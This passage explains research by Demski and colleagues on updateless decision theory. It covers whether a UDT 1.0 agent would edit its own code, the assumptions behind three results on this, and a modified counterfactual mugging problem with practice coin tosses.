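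The assumption may also fail in ASP, where one-boxers get $1,000,000 only if the predictor can follow their reasoning. An agent whose reasoning was too complicated for the predictor could gain the money by editing itself to one-box through simpler reasoning.

A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one response at a time, so it can prefer to become a UDT 1.1 agent. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability r, green is worth 10(1 − r) and red is worth 5r, so it chooses red when r is above two thirds. It would do better as a UDT 1.1 agent. The second result therefore adds an assumption that rules out such traps. If a policy is at least as good overall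 as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each of that policy's responses to be at least as good as its own. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

They also wanted a result for an agent that can't predict exactly what it will do later, as is true of any agent that has to go on thinking. The third result allows for this. It again concerns UDT 1.0 and makes five assumptions:

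- Each edit changes the agent's response to exactly one other situation, and the new response is not itself an edit.
- Making an edit is worth the same as leaving the code alone and learning that the agent would give the new response anyway.
- The agent expects the response that its own joint calculation will recommend for the other situation to be worth at least as much as the best response it can name now.
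- It is certain that the response it will find best in that situation, taken alone, is also the one it would choose if it planned both responses together.
- It is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it need not know what this will lead it to do.

By the second assumption, any edit the agent might make to its code is worth no more than the best pair of responses it could choose for the two situations. The third and fourth assumptions imply that the agent's own later choice will do at least as well as the second response in that pair. By the fifth, the agent already expects to make that choice. It can therefore do at least as well by leaving its code alone as by editing it.

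Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is very strong. They compare it to a chess player knowing how good her next move will be before she knows what it is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction. All three results take the agent's starting beliefs as given, although an agent that has barely begun to think may believe almost anything.

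To show how an updateless agent might cope with poor starting beliefs, they modify counterfactual mugging. Omega asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. The coin is biased to an unknown degree, but Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses. In one version, Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses. The agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. In the other version, Omega averages over every series of practice tosses that the agent might have seen. The agent should pay regardless of what the tosses suggest about the bias. UDT 1.1 makes the right choice in both versions, because it takes account of the practice tosses exactly when Omega does.

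Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its calculations the same way, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to. Such an agent might not need a fixed early stage like the one in Demski's 2017 algorithm. But it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent thinks for longer. They propose using the agent's entire list of beliefs at a given moment. A logical inductor can't yet do this, because a statement describing all its later prices is far longer than any statement it can currently price. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposes extra rules for beliefs about such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules, with some further constraints, would let them adapt UDT 1.0 to agents that are still working things out.
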